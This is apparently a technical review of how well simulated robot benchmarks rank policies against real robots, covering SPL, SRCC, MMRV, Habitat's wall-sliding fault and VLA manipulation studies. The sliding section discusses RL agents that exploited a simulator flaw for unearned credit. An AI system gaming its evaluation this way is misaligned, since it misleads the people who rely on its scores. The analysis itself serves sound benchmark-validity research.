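Navigation researchers usually report two scores instead of return. One is the success rate. The other is *success weighted by path length* (SPL), which also rewards short routes:

SPL = (1/N) Σ Sᵢ · lᵢ / max(pᵢ, lᵢ)

where N is the number of episodes, Sᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, lᵢ is the length of the shortest route and pᵢ is the distance the agent travelled. An agent that travels 5 metres to a goal 4 metres away scores 0.8. If it stops just outside the 20 cm limit, it scores 0. Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020), in *ObjectNav Revisited*, point out that this all-or-nothing rule makes SPL noisy.

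Kadian and colleagues introduced the *sim-vs-real correlation coefficient* (SRCC), which is Pearson's r between the models' scores in simulation and their scores in reality. It is therefore not a rank correlation, though they note that one could be used instead. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, still lists the SRCC among the standard measures. According to the survey, a low SRCC makes a simulator a poor basis for design decisions even if the agents do well on the real robot on average.

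The meaning of the coefficient also depends on what is being ranked. *Automatically Improving Simulation Physics for Articulated Objects* (2026) computes it across simulated objects, such as doors or drawers, instead of agents. A high value then means that the simulator accurately predicts which objects are hard to operate, which doesn't help in choosing an agent.

For the nine navigation models, Kadian and colleagues found these values before and after they changed the simulator's settings:

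| Measure | 2019 contest settings | Retuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| SRCC, success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
| SRCC, SPL | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Reversed pairs, SPL | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Kendall's tau, SPL | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Spearman's rho, SPL | 0.70 | 0.90 |

Tau comes from the number of reversed pairs, as (27 − 9)/36 and (31 − 5)/36, and rho comes from the published scores of the nine models. If two models are drawn at random, the chance that the one with the higher simulated SPL also does better on the robot rises from 75% to 86%.

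The rank correlation under the old settings was not especially low. The coefficient for success was much worse because of a ceiling effect. All but one of the models succeeded in nearly every simulated episode, while their success rates on the robot varied widely.

### Sliding along walls

Agents scored near the maximum in simulation, but their scores varied widely in reality, so something was making the simulated task too easy. Kadian and colleagues traced this to how Habitat handled collisions. When a forward step would have taken an agent into a wall, the simulator moved it to the free spot nearest the intended position, so the agent in effect slid along the wall. Video games commonly work this way because it makes characters easier to steer, and several other research simulators did the same by default.

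Sliding helped agents in two ways. An agent that steered into the corner of a box could end up on the other side, whereas a real robot would have stopped on contact. The simulator also measured the distance travelled as a straight line between the agent's positions before and after the step, even if that line passed through the obstacle. Agents therefore received full SPL credit for shortcuts that no robot could take.

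The remedy was to switch sliding off, so that a simulated agent stops when it hits something. Here are the SPL scores of all nine models:

| Input | Training noise | Sliding in training | Real robot | Simulator, sliding on | Simulator, sliding off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | Full | No | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Estimated depth | Full | No | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Depth | None | Yes | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
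| Colour | None | Yes | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Depth | Half | No | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Estimated depth | None | Yes | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| Estimated depth | Half | No | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Colour | Full | No | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| Colour | Half | No | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Turning sliding off had the largest effect on the estimated-depth model that had trained with sliding. With sliding on, this model nearly matched the best model in the simulator but came sixth on the robot, and it was involved in four of the nine reversals. With sliding off, its simulated score fell from 0.80 to 0.44, which placed it sixth in the simulator as well and removed all four reversals.

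The three models trained with sliding and without noise are the closest to what a contestant would have built in 2019. Under the old settings, the simulator ranked estimated depth first, colour second and depth third. On the real robot, the order was reversed. Three models with real scores between 0.58 and 0.64 are weak evidence, but this comparison matters most for the contest, and the simulator's ranking was no use for it.

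Of all nine models, the depth model trained with full noise ranked first under both the old and new simulator settings, and it also performed best on the robot. The old settings were therefore enough to pick the best model, but they gave it a lead of only 0.01, compared with 0.06 under the new settings.

The three models trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the robot, against 0.55 for the other six, so learning with the fault did not make them perform poorly on the robot overall. These scores support a milder claim than the one made by Kadian and colleagues, who describe the sliding agents as cheating and write that such policies fail disastrously in the real world. When the researchers switched sliding off, the models trained with it lost 0.20 in simulation on average, and the others lost 0.13. Any agent that bumps into things scores higher if the simulator lets it slide past them, whether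 or not it learned to exploit sliding. The fault therefore affected both what the agents learned and how the simulator scored them, and changing the test settings corrects only the scoring.

### Tuning a benchmark to raise its correlation

The researchers found the new settings by treating the simulator itself as something to optimise. If θ stands for its settings, S(θ) for the models' simulated scores under those settings and R for their real scores, the aim is to find

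max over θ of SRCC(S(θ), R)

Because the models stay fixed and R does not depend on θ, a lab has to run the robot only once and can then try any number of simulator settings. Kadian and colleagues tried 22 combinations, turning sliding on or off and raising actuation noise in steps of a tenth from zero to the full level measured on a LoCoBot. Turning off both sliding and noise gave the highest coefficient.

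The procedure used the same nine models, on the same routes, both to choose the settings and to measure the improvement. With enough settings to try, one will fit nine points well by luck, and its coefficient will overstate how well the simulator predicts a tenth model's performance. The usual safeguard is to choose the settings with some of the models and compute the coefficient on the others, but nine models are hardly enough to split.

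The paper answers this in two ways. First, Kadian and colleagues could show the slides in the agents' paths and explain why a real robot cannot repeat them, so the case against sliding does not depend on the coefficient alone. Second, they published the full results of the search. With sliding off, the SPL coefficient generally rose as noise fell, and with sliding on it was lower overall and peaked at 0.4 of the full noise. A lucky combination would have been more likely to stand out from its neighbours than to sit at the end of a trend.

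The settings chosen by the search also limit how much luck could have affected the result. Like the 2019 contest settings, they include no actuation noise, so the two differ only in whether the simulator allows sliding. Anyone who had watched the agents slide could have proposed that change in advance.

The zero-noise setting is harder to accept as realistic, since real motors make errors. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their noise model was too simple, or that its data came from a robot and surroundings too different from theirs. Modelling a real feature badly can evidently make a simulator's ranking worse. The best settings for ranking models may also differ from those for training them. For each of the three kinds of input, the model trained with full noise did better on the robot than the one trained with half.

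### How firm is the improvement?

With nine models, the 95% Fisher interval for the success coefficient is −0.55 to 0.75 under the old settings and 0.41 to 0.97 under the new ones. For SPL, the intervals are −0.10 to 0.90 and 0.50 to 0.97. It is therefore reasonably certain that the correlation is positive under the new settings, but its size remains uncertain. The old settings might have been anything from misleading to very good.

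The model that fits worst is the estimated-depth model trained with half noise, which had a simulated SPL of only 0.37 under the old settings but reached 0.53 on the robot. Leaving it out raises the old SPL coefficient from 0.60 to 0.79. The new coefficient is 0.91 without it, so the gain from the new settings shrinks from 0.27 to 0.12. Without this model, rho still rises from 0.67 under the old settings to 0.87 under the new ones, the same gain of 0.20 as with all nine models. For choosing a model, the improvement does not depend on this one case.

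The three room arrangements provide another check. Kadian and colleagues published each model's SPL in each arrangement, from which one can compute the coefficients separately:

| Arrangement | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Medium | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Hard | 0.22 | 0.60 |

The largest gain is in the hard arrangement, which had the most boxes to slide around, and this is consistent with the explanation. The medium arrangement shows no gain. Each real score is based on only 15 episodes, so differences of 0.1 or 0.2 mean little, but the table gives reason to doubt that the simulator's 0.875 would hold in every room.

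Noise in the real scores matters for the full set too. A model that succeeds 70% of the time and earns 0.8 for its route each time it succeeds has an SPL of 0.56, close to the average on the robot. Over 45 independent episodes, the standard error of that SPL is about 0.055. The models in second to sixth place on the robot scored between 0.66 and 0.58, so their order could easily change if the experiment were repeated. Four of the five remaining reversals are between models in this group.

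The same estimate puts the reliability of the real scores at about 0.8, which limits any correlation with them to about 0.89. The value of 0.875 is close to that limit and is probably partly due to luck.

Kadian and colleagues also tested predictions for individual arrangements and routes. The simulator predicted a model's performance in a single arrangement less well than its overall performance, and it could not reliably predict performance on a single route. A lab can use it to compare models, but not to find out whether a given robot will complete a particular route.

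### Pretrained visual representations

Silwal, Yadav and colleagues (2023) applied the coefficient to a wider set of tasks in *What Do We Learn from a Large-Scale Study of Pre-Trained Visual Representations*. A *pretrained visual representation* is a network, trained on large collections of images or videos, that turns a picture into a list of numbers a robot policy can take as input. They compared five such networks on three robots, in five tasks that ranged from pushing a cube to finding a place shown in a photograph.

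The correlation changed even more in a study of four manipulation tasks than it did with sliding. Scores from an existing simulated benchmark, CortexBench, had an SRCC of −0.475 with scores on real robots, while scores from simulations built to match the real set-ups more closely had an SRCC of 0.895 (0.929 in the paper's introduction). The researchers changed several things together, including the number of demonstrations the policies learned from and the rule for choosing which checkpoint to test, so the difference cannot be attributed to a single flaw, as it was to sliding in Habitat. The policies also learned by imitating demonstrations, not by reinforcement learning, and the ones run on real robots had learned from real demonstrations. The study therefore compares two versions of a training procedure, whereas Kadian and colleagues ran the same trained model in simulation and on the real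 robot.

Each point in the plot is one network on one task, so differences in difficulty between tasks can dominate both coefficients. This could have produced the negative value. In drawer opening, for example, every network scored 100% on CortexBench's version of the task but only 27% to 67% on the real drawer. If the five networks are instead ranked by their average over all of CortexBench and by their average over the five real tasks, rho is 0.50. Five networks are too few to trust that number, but it gives no sign that the benchmark ranks networks backwards.

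Pooling also inflates the correlation for the matched simulations. Within each of the four tasks, rho between simulated and real success averages about 0.67 in the main results. That average falls to about 0.4 if one network's figure on the cube task is changed from the main table's 46% to the appendix's 30%. The matched simulations probably help in choosing a network, though much less than 0.895 implies.

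The photograph task is the most relevant to benchmark returns, because its policies were trained by reinforcement learning in Habitat and then run unchanged on a robot. For the five networks and a sixth trained from scratch, rho between simulated and real success is 0.72, with an interval from about −0.35 to 0.97. The simulator separated good networks from poor ones but could not rank the good ones. Three of the good ones succeeded in 60% to 61% of simulated episodes, but in 50%, 60% and 90% of ten episodes each on the robot.

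Silwal and colleagues also report results on this task for eight variants of one network, for which rho is −0.28. That value deserves little weight because, according to the appendix, three of the eight never ran on the robot.

The manipulation policies trained in simulation mostly failed on real hardware. In the reaching task, all five networks scored at least 80% in simulation and zero on the robot. The networks cannot be ranked when every real score is zero, so a good correlation for policies trained on real data does not guarantee that policies trained in the simulator will work at all.

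### What later contests did about sliding

The next contest, AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* (2020), switched sliding off for PointGoal navigation, citing the experiments by Kadian and colleagues. It also removed the exact position sensor, added noise to the cameras and movements, and matched the simulated body to the LoCoBot. The five best teams could go on to a related contest with a round on a real robot.

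The measured correlation supports only some of these changes. The movement noise came from the same LoCoBot measurements that Kadian and colleagues had used, but in their search the best amount of noise was zero. They had also kept the position sensor, with the laser scanner as its real counterpart. The coefficients of 0.844 and 0.875 therefore do not apply to the 2020 contest, which was more realistic in several respects but had not been shown to rank agents better.

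The 2020 version was certainly harder. Deitke, Batra and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*, report that the winning SPL with a depth camera fell from 0.948 in 2019 to 0.21 in 2020, with a success rate of 0.28. According to *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022), methods from the easier version succeeded only about 5% of the time when applied directly. It is unclear how much of the fall came from removing sliding, because so much else changed at the same time. Within about a year, the best scores were near a ceiling again. The 2021 winner reached a success rate of 0.96, against a maximum of 0.99 for an agent with perfect knowledge of its position, and the organisers retired the task as solved.

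Sliding is still allowed in some related research on agents that follow written directions, such as "walk past the sofa and stop at the stairs". *MATCH* (2026) reports that R2R-CE, one of the two standard benchmarks, lets agents slide along obstacles, while the other, RxR-CE, forbids it. *Bridging the Gap Between Learning in Discrete and Continuous Environments* (2022) compares two kinds of agent on RxR-CE under both rules. Both did significantly better with sliding, and agents easily got stuck without it.

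The winners of a 2022 contest on RxR-CE observed that most existing agents did not account for collisions. They added a simple controller that compares successive camera images (*1st Place Solutions for RxR-Habitat Vision-and-Language Navigation Competition*, 2022). If the image has not changed after a step, the controller treats the agent as stuck and tries other directions.

R2R-CE may still rank agents correctly for a real robot, because sliding would not change the ranking if it helped every agent equally. In the laboratory, though, switching sliding off lowered one model's score by 0.36 and did not lower another's. Someone choosing an agent for a robot that stops on contact should at least rerun the leading candidates with sliding off, which needs no robot.

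## Robot manipulation: ranking policies across simulators, perturbations and real robots

Several groups have made the same kind of comparison with robot arms that Kadian and colleagues made with a navigating robot. Many of the robot-arm policies learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, not from rewards, so the results show how the rank test works on agents in general but are not direct evidence about reinforcement learning. The usual score is the success rate, which equals the average return if a successful episode has a return of 1 and a failed one has a return of 0, so the same calculations apply.

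Most of these policies are *vision-language-action* (VLA) models, which take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the mug on the plate", and output arm movements. Three related VLA models, π0, π0-FAST and π0.5, appear in several of the studies below.

### Weighing reversals by what they cost

Robotics researchers often report the *mean maximum rank violation* (MMRV) next to a correlation. It weights each reversal by the gap in real performance that the reversal hides. Xiao, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *H2RBench*, take the measure from SIMPLER, an earlier set of simulated tasks that imitate real robot set-ups, and write it for N policies as

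MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |rᵢ − rⱼ| · 1[(sᵢ < sⱼ) ≠ (rᵢ < rⱼ)]

where sᵢ is policy i's success rate in simulation and rᵢ its success rate on the real robot. The last factor is 1 if simulation and reality order the pair differently and 0 otherwise. For each policy, the tester finds the misordered partner with the largest real gap, then averages these gaps over all policies. Zero is the best value, and 0.05 means that a policy's worst misordering hides 5 percentage points of real success on average.

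Here are invented success rates for three policies in two simulators:

| | Real robot | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Policy B | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Policy C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Rho with real robot | | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| MMRV | | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Simulator 1 has the higher rho because it ties A with B but reverses no pair. The formula counts a tie in simulation as a violation only for the weaker policy, so only B contributes, and the MMRV is 0.36/3 = 0.12. Simulator 2 swaps B and C, which differ by only 0.04 on the robot, so its MMRV is (0.04 + 0.04)/3, or about 0.03. A lab that wants the best policy is better off with simulator 2, which ranks A first. With simulator 1, the lab has to choose arbitrarily between A and B, and if it picks B, the success rate on the robot is 36 percentage points lower.

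MMRV cannot exceed the largest gap between any two policies' real scores. If every policy succeeds in 0% to 5% of real episodes, even a fully reversed ranking has an MMRV of 0.05 or less. A low MMRV can therefore mean either that the simulator ranks policies well or that their real scores are close together.

### High correlations between different things

Three papers from 2026 report how well simulated scores agree with real ones. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 230,000 simulated indoor scenes and a benchmark of eight kinds of task. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated benchmark with 44 tasks. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three existing simulators on the same policies. The intervals below come from the Fisher formula, not from the papers.

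| Source | One data point is | Points | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, picking up objects | a policy | at least 8 if none tie | ρ = 0.98 | 0.84 to 1.00 for eight |
| X Square Robot, general tasks | a task | 5 | r = 0.96 | 0.51 to 1.00 |
| X Square Robot, all matched tasks | a task | 8 | r = 0.74 | 0.07 to 0.95 |
| *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation*, best simulator | a policy | 5 | ρ = 0.70, averaged over four perturbations | −0.59 to 0.98 for a single ρ of 0.70 |

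The MolmoSpaces result is the strongest evidence that a simulator can rank policies. Besides the rho of 0.98, Kim and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of 0.96. They don't say how many policies they compared, but without ties, a rho that rounds to 0.98 requires at least eight. They describe only four kinds of manipulation policy, the three π models and one called CAP, so the comparison presumably includes several versions of some. Related versions are not independent draws, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the interval in the table.

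The real scores come from 752 picking tasks in RoboArena, a project in which different institutions test policies on their own robots. The simulated scenes are not copies of the real ones, so the correlation is between policies' average scores across many simulated scenes and their average scores across many real ones. It may be much lower for any particular kitchen. Kim and colleagues also found positive correlations for opening and closing things such as drawers, but with wider error bars because there were fewer real episodes.

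Changing only the wording of the instruction can also turn a clear lead in simulation into a near-tie. π0 came within 1 point of π0.5 when the picking instruction used verbs common in the policies' training data, but trailed by 14 points with other wordings.

X2Real's correlations are across tasks for a single policy, so they can't show whether simulation ranks policies correctly. X Square Robot trained the policy, Wall-OSS-0.5, further on real demonstrations only, then ran it on eight real tasks and on simulated copies of them. The correlation of 0.96 means that the tasks that were hard for the policy on the robot were mostly also hard for it in simulation.

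The fall from 0.96 to 0.74 comes from three precision tasks. In one of them, the policy put a pair of glasses on a shelf in 70% of real episodes and never in simulation. X Square Robot's recordings suggest that this is because the policy often misses at first in simulation and has to try again, as it did about ten times in one episode of picking up a spoon. Retrying works for a spoon, and the policy still succeeded in 80% of simulated episodes, against 100% on the robot. But a clumsy attempt at picking up glasses can fold the legs and leave the policy in a situation it never saw in training. The simulator's errors affected both tasks but lowered the success rate much more where a mistake was hard to undo. The simulator could therefore misrank two equally precise policies if only one is good at recovering from mistakes, though testing this would take more than one policy.

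X Square Robot compares four policies in the simulator under training-like and randomised conditions. The policies rank in the same order under both, so rho is 1, although the leader's success rate falls from 53.9% to 34.3%. Two unrelated rankings of four policies would match exactly one time in 24. Wall-OSS-0.5, which the company had chosen for the real-robot comparison because of its results on a real benchmark, comes last. All four policies had trained on simulated demonstrations for this test, so its last place does not contradict those results, but it is a reason to get real-robot scores for the other three.

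### Five policies in three simulators

*A Practical Recipe* is closest to the question a buyer would ask. The researchers ran π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and two versions of another VLA model, GR00T, on nine tabletop tasks. They changed the scene's appearance (vision), the positions of objects (layout), the wording of the instruction (language) or the object to be handled. Each policy had 20 simulated episodes and 5 real ones for every task and type of change. These are the values of rho between simulated and real rankings, with MMRV in brackets:

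| Change | VLA-Arena | SIMPLER | REALM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 0.00 (0.188) | 0.70 (0.102) | 0.60 (0.046) |
| Layout | 0.80 (0.016) | 0.30 (0.056) | 0.90 (0.008) |
| Language | 1.00 (0.000) | 0.20 (0.226) | 0.60 (0.042) |
| New object | 0.50 (0.035) | not available | 0.70 (0.023) |

The vision row shows rho and MMRV disagreeing on real data, as they did in the invented example. SIMPLER is the better simulator by rho. It reverses two pairs of policies and REALM reverses three, but REALM's MMRV is less than half of SIMPLER's because the policies it reverses performed more alike on the robot.

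REALM has the best averages, with a rho of 0.70 and an MMRV of 0.030. VLA-Arena beats it on language but is useless on vision. With five policies, swapping two neighbours in the ranking changes rho by 0.1. Each real score averages at most 45 episodes, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points, and several of these swaps could be noise. The results are more reassuring for picking the best policy. REALM ranks π0.5 first under all four changes, and on the real robot π0.5 came first under three and second under the other.

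The recipe is to train the policies briefly on data from the simulator before testing them there. The reasoning is that without this training, a policy's simulated score reflects both its ability and its unfamiliarity with the simulator's graphics and physics. In REALM, the training raised the average rho from 0.70 to 0.875 and halved the MMRV to 0.015. With too much of it, a policy may learn fixed movements that hide how well it generalises. The researchers had picked REALM because it agreed best with the real scores, and they measured the improvement with the same five policies and real robot. As with the retuned navigation simulator, a sixth policy would be a fairer test.

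They also checked whether the simulators differed only because their versions of a task did not match exactly, for example in the object to be grasped. In REALM, they replaced the banana in one task with corn, a carrot and three other objects. Success rates changed but the ranking of the policies did not, which suggests that the exact object affects ranking less than the simulator's general realism does.

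### Sixteen pairs from four methods

H2RBench compares ways of teaching robots from videos of people. Xiao and colleagues tested four methods on four tasks: placing a mug on a plate, stacking bowls, putting a toy donut on a peg and putting three blocks in a box. For each method and task, they trained one policy with simulated robot demonstrations and tested it in simulation, then trained another with real robot demonstrations and tested it on the robot. Both policies also learned from real human videos. Because no single policy ran both in simulation and on the robot, the comparison is between training methods.

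Four methods give only four points per task, which Xiao and colleagues rightly consider too few for a stable rho. They instead pooled all 16 method-task pairs and found a Pearson correlation of 0.89 and a rho of 0.85. Pooling lets differences in task difficulty raise the correlation, and those differences are large here, with average simulated success of 65% for the mug and 13% for the donut.

The published results allow a rough estimate of the effect. About 73% of the variance in simulated success lies between tasks. If the same is true of real success, and average success per task correlates perfectly between simulation and reality, the pooled Pearson correlation would be about 0.73 even if the simulator ranked the methods within each task at random. Under the same assumptions, the observed 0.89 corresponds to a much weaker but still useful correlation of about 0.6 within tasks.

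The MMRV avoids this problem because Xiao and colleagues computed it within each task before averaging. It is 0 for the mug, 0.033 for the blocks, 0.037 for the donut and 0.171 for the bowls. The donut value may be low partly because three of the four methods succeeded in fewer than 8% of simulated episodes, which left little to rank. For the bowls, a method's worst misordering involves a gap in real success of 17 percentage points on average, so the overall 0.85 is not a reliable guide for a lab that wants to stack bowls.

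Much of the disagreement comes from one method, AMPLIFY, which predicts how points in the image will move. Without it, the average MMRV falls from 0.060 to 0.007. Xiao and colleagues suggest that AMPLIFY depends on smooth demonstrations. A motion planner produced the simulated demonstrations, while people steering the robot by hand produced the real ones, which are less regular. If they are right, the simulator's physics is not at fault, and rendering the bowls more realistically would not help. Agreement was better when the methods learned from robot demonstrations alone (rho = 0.94, MMRV = 0.014) than when they also learned from the human videos, which the benchmark exists to evaluate.

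Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *SimFoundry*, report a mean Pearson correlation of 0.911 between simulated and real results, and an MMRV of 0.018, for five types of policy on seven tasks. The word "mean" suggests that they calculated a correlation for each task and averaged them. If so, differences in task difficulty cannot have inflated the figure, but each correlation rests on only five points. They also tested PolaRiS, an earlier system for building simulated copies of real scenes, and its correlation was more than 0.59 lower. Xiao and colleagues used PolaRiS to build all of H2RBench except the scene reconstruction, and got 0.89. That figure is hard to compare with the PolaRiS result in *SimFoundry*, because Ranawaka and colleagues did not train their policies in the simulator and pooled their results differently. At the least, the correlation is not a fixed property of a simulator,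 so a lab cannot assume that a published figure applies to its own policies.

### LIBERO-Pro2.0: one simulator, many perturbations

In all these comparisons, the shift is from simulation to reality. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) instead changes the conditions within simulation. It extends LIBERO, a widely used set of tabletop tasks on which many policies now score close to the maximum. The researchers had noticed that successful policies carried out the usual grasp even with the target object removed, and made nearly the same movements when the instruction was meaningless.

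They tested 17 policies on eight tasks, first in the ordinary (*nominal*) setting and then with 42 perturbations. Of these, 22 are *static*, meaning they are in place before the episode starts, and 20 are *runtime*, meaning they begin while the robot is moving. Nominal success ranged from 63.8% to 98.5%. Each policy's success rate fell by an average of 25 to 42 percentage points under static perturbations and 17 to 33 under runtime ones.

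As evidence that rankings also change, the researchers compare π0.5 with FastWAM, a *world-action model*, which is a type of policy that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. FastWAM led in the nominal setting, by 97.8% to 93.3%, but trailed under runtime perturbations, by 70.1% to 73.8%. When objects or goals moved during the episode, or something blocked the path, π0.5 succeeded 60.5% of the time and FastWAM 43.6%. FastWAM was ahead under runtime changes to the environment, the observations and the execution of actions, so it may well be the better choice where objects stay in place.

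One reversed pair is weak evidence about the whole ranking. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not report rank correlations in its main results, so the values below are newly calculated from its published success rates. Each is Spearman's rho between nominal success and success under one type of perturbation, with average ranks for ties. The "top 14" columns leave out the three policies with nominal success below 85%.

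| Perturbation type | Static, all 17 | Static, top 14 | Runtime, all 17 | Runtime, top 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition (such as moved objects) | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Environment | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Observation | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Execution | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| Robot state | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Language | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Average success | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

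The nominal ranking predicts performance under perturbation better than the FastWAM example suggests. For average success under runtime perturbations, rho is 0.93, with an interval from about 0.76 to 0.98, and only 14 of 135 untied pairs reverse. The intervals are somewhat too narrow because the 17 policies include four versions of OpenVLA-OFT and the three π models.

Static observation changes are the exception, with a rho of 0.01. They reduced average success to 47%, about as far as static condition changes did (45%), but rho for the condition changes is 0.68, so the severity of a perturbation does not determine how much it reorders the policies. Under these observation changes, FastWAM falls from second in the nominal ranking to last, with 5.2% success, and π0 rises from last to fourth, with 60%.

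Changes to the camera are probably the main reason. The static observation group includes a change in camera calibration, after which π0 succeeded in half of the episodes on one of LIBERO's four task suites and π0.5 succeeded in none. In the runtime results, the camera change is part of the environment group, which has the lowest rho of the six. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera ranks thirteenth in the nominal setting but second and third in these two groups, possibly because it has one fewer camera view that could cause errors.

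The value of 0.37 for static execution changes deserves less attention. The group contains only one perturbation, and nine of the 17 policies never succeeded under it, so they are tied in the ranking.

The best nominal scores are also close to the 100% ceiling. For 14 of the policies, the nominal percentage is a multiple of 1/240, which suggests 30 episodes on each of the eight tasks. With that many episodes, a success rate near 97.5% has a standard error of about 1 point. The top five policies score between 97.1% and 98.5%, so their order is largely due to chance. Under runtime perturbations, the same five range from 64.6% to 81.8%. The nominal score would have been a good way to shortlist policies but not to choose among those shortlisted.

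The guess would have been a good one. LingBot-VA, the nominal leader, also has the highest average under runtime perturbations and is only 2.5 points behind the best policy under static ones. Under static observation changes, however, it succeeds in 35.7% of episodes, compared with 70.8% for the best policy.

### A faithful simulator can have an uninformative nominal score

A rho of 0.98 between simulated and real picking is consistent with a rho of 0.01 between nominal and perturbed success, because the first compares simulation with reality under broadly similar conditions, while the second compares two sets of conditions in the same simulator. If moving the camera reorders policies on a real robot, a perfect simulator would reorder them in the same way, and its nominal ranking would predict the perturbed ranking just as poorly as the real robot's does.

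Someone who uses a nominal simulated score to choose a policy for a changed real setting depends on both links. If the simulator's errors have nothing to do with the policies' response to the change, then for Pearson correlations

r(simulated nominal, real perturbed) = r(simulated nominal, real nominal) × r(real nominal, real perturbed)

If the first link is 0.96 and the second is 0.3, their product is 0.29. Better graphics or physics could raise that to 0.30 at most.

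*A Practical Recipe* shows that real-robot rankings under different kinds of change can agree only weakly. Rho between two such rankings ranges from 0.2 for vision and language to 0.9 for vision and new objects. It averages 0.65 over all six pairs of changes, slightly below REALM's average agreement with reality before the extra training. Knowing how five policies ranked on a real robot under one change was therefore about as informative about their ranking under another as simulating that other change. Part of the disagreement between the real rankings is noise from the small number of episodes.

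It is better to simulate the change the robot will face and to check that the simulated version affects policies as the real one does. In *A Practical Recipe*, new objects hurt performance on the real robot most, followed by layout changes. REALM reproduced that order, but in VLA-Arena layout changes hurt performance by far the most, so an average over its perturbations would give too much weight to a policy's ability to handle new layouts.

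The timing of the change has to match too. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, LingBot-VA succeeded in 56.7% of episodes when the target location for an object was changed before the episode began, and in 29.2% when it moved during the episode. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with 6.3% success when the change came before the episode and 60.8% when it came during it.

Combined perturbations are harder still. Five of the policies each succeeded in about 70% or more of episodes under either of two static perturbations alone, but in only 9% to 13% when both were present. A policy that solved one of the eight tasks every time and none of the others would score 12.5%. These scores are too low and too close together to rank the policies, so a tester who expects several changes at once needs an easier combined test before any correlation with it is informative.

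## Continuous control under changed physics, sensors and actuators

Most of the robot-arm policies in those comparisons learned by copying demonstrations, whereas the agents in simulated walking and balancing tasks learn from reward. In these *continuous control* tasks, each action is a list of real numbers, usually the torques at a robot's joints. Common bodies are the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker and the HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional runner. Researchers have perturbed these tasks in hundreds of ways, but they mostly compare average scores, and few publish each algorithm's return on both the original and the shifted task.

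### What each perturbation changes

The examples in the table come from three test suites. *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) varies masses, friction and outside forces. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) adds disturbances to observations, actions and rewards. The RobustRLlib library (Chen and colleagues) includes all of these and adds delays.

| Perturbation | Example | What changes |
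|---|---|---|
| Mass or friction | Floor friction for the Walker between 0.1 and 4.0, normally 0.7 | The task itself |
| Sensor noise | Random error with standard deviation 0.10 in every observed number | What the agent sees |
| Altered actions | 0.05 added to every motor command | What the agent can do |
| Delay | Every command takes effect 8 milliseconds late | What the agent can do |
| Corrupted rewards | Random error with standard deviation 0.10 in the reward during training | What the agent learns |

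Changing the task may also change the best possible return. A Walker may be unable to move as fast on a slippery floor as on a normal one, however good its policy, so a lower return need not mean that the policy is fragile. Rank correlation can still be used, because every agent faces the same floor. Sensor noise does not change the body or the floor, and a policy that averages its readings over several steps might lose little return.

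Weaker motors could be classed as a change in either physics or actuators. Chen and colleagues class them as a change in physics, but cutting every motor to 80% of its strength has the same effect as multiplying every command by 0.8. A policy could compensate with larger commands, up to the limit. It cannot compensate this way for random noise in its commands, because each error shows only after the robot has moved.

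Corrupted rewards differ from the other shifts because a trained policy normally acts on observations alone, so changing the reward cannot change what it does. If a tester added zero-mean random errors to the test rewards, the true ranking would stay the same and the scores would only become less reliable. Gu et al. and Chen et al. therefore corrupt the rewards during training and score the resulting policy without corruption. This tests the learning algorithm, but it does not give an OOD return for a policy trained in the ordinary way.

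### One algorithm under several disturbances

Robust Gymnasium has more than sixty tasks. Its *disruptors* can alter the observation or reward the agent receives, the action the environment receives, or the environment itself. The disturbance can be random, or an adversary can choose it to do as much harm as possible. One adversary is a language model that receives the current state and reward and outputs a falsified state. This adversary lowered PPO's return more than uniform random noise did.

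Gu and colleagues use two evaluation procedures. In *post-training* evaluation, an agent trains without the disturbance and encounters it only in the test, so the result is an OOD return. In *in-training* evaluation, the disturbance is present during both training and testing, so the test is in-distribution, though hard. All their comparisons of robust, safe and multi-agent algorithms use in-training evaluation.

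Wibowo and colleagues tabulate the suite's results for PPO on HalfCheetah, the running robot from the earlier example of sensor and action noise. Without noise, PPO's return is 5,751.

| Where the noise enters | Return, standard deviation 0.10 | Return, standard deviation 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Observations, in the test only | 901 | 616 |
| Actions, in the test only | 3,790 | 3,072 |
| Rewards, in training only | 6,812 | 6,351 |

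Noise with the same standard deviation can be more severe for some variables than for others, which may explain part of the gap between sensor noise and action noise. An error of 0.10 is large for a variable that hardly changes and trivial for one that ranges from −10 to 10. One of the noise settings in RobustRLlib accounts for this by scaling the error to each variable's usual spread.

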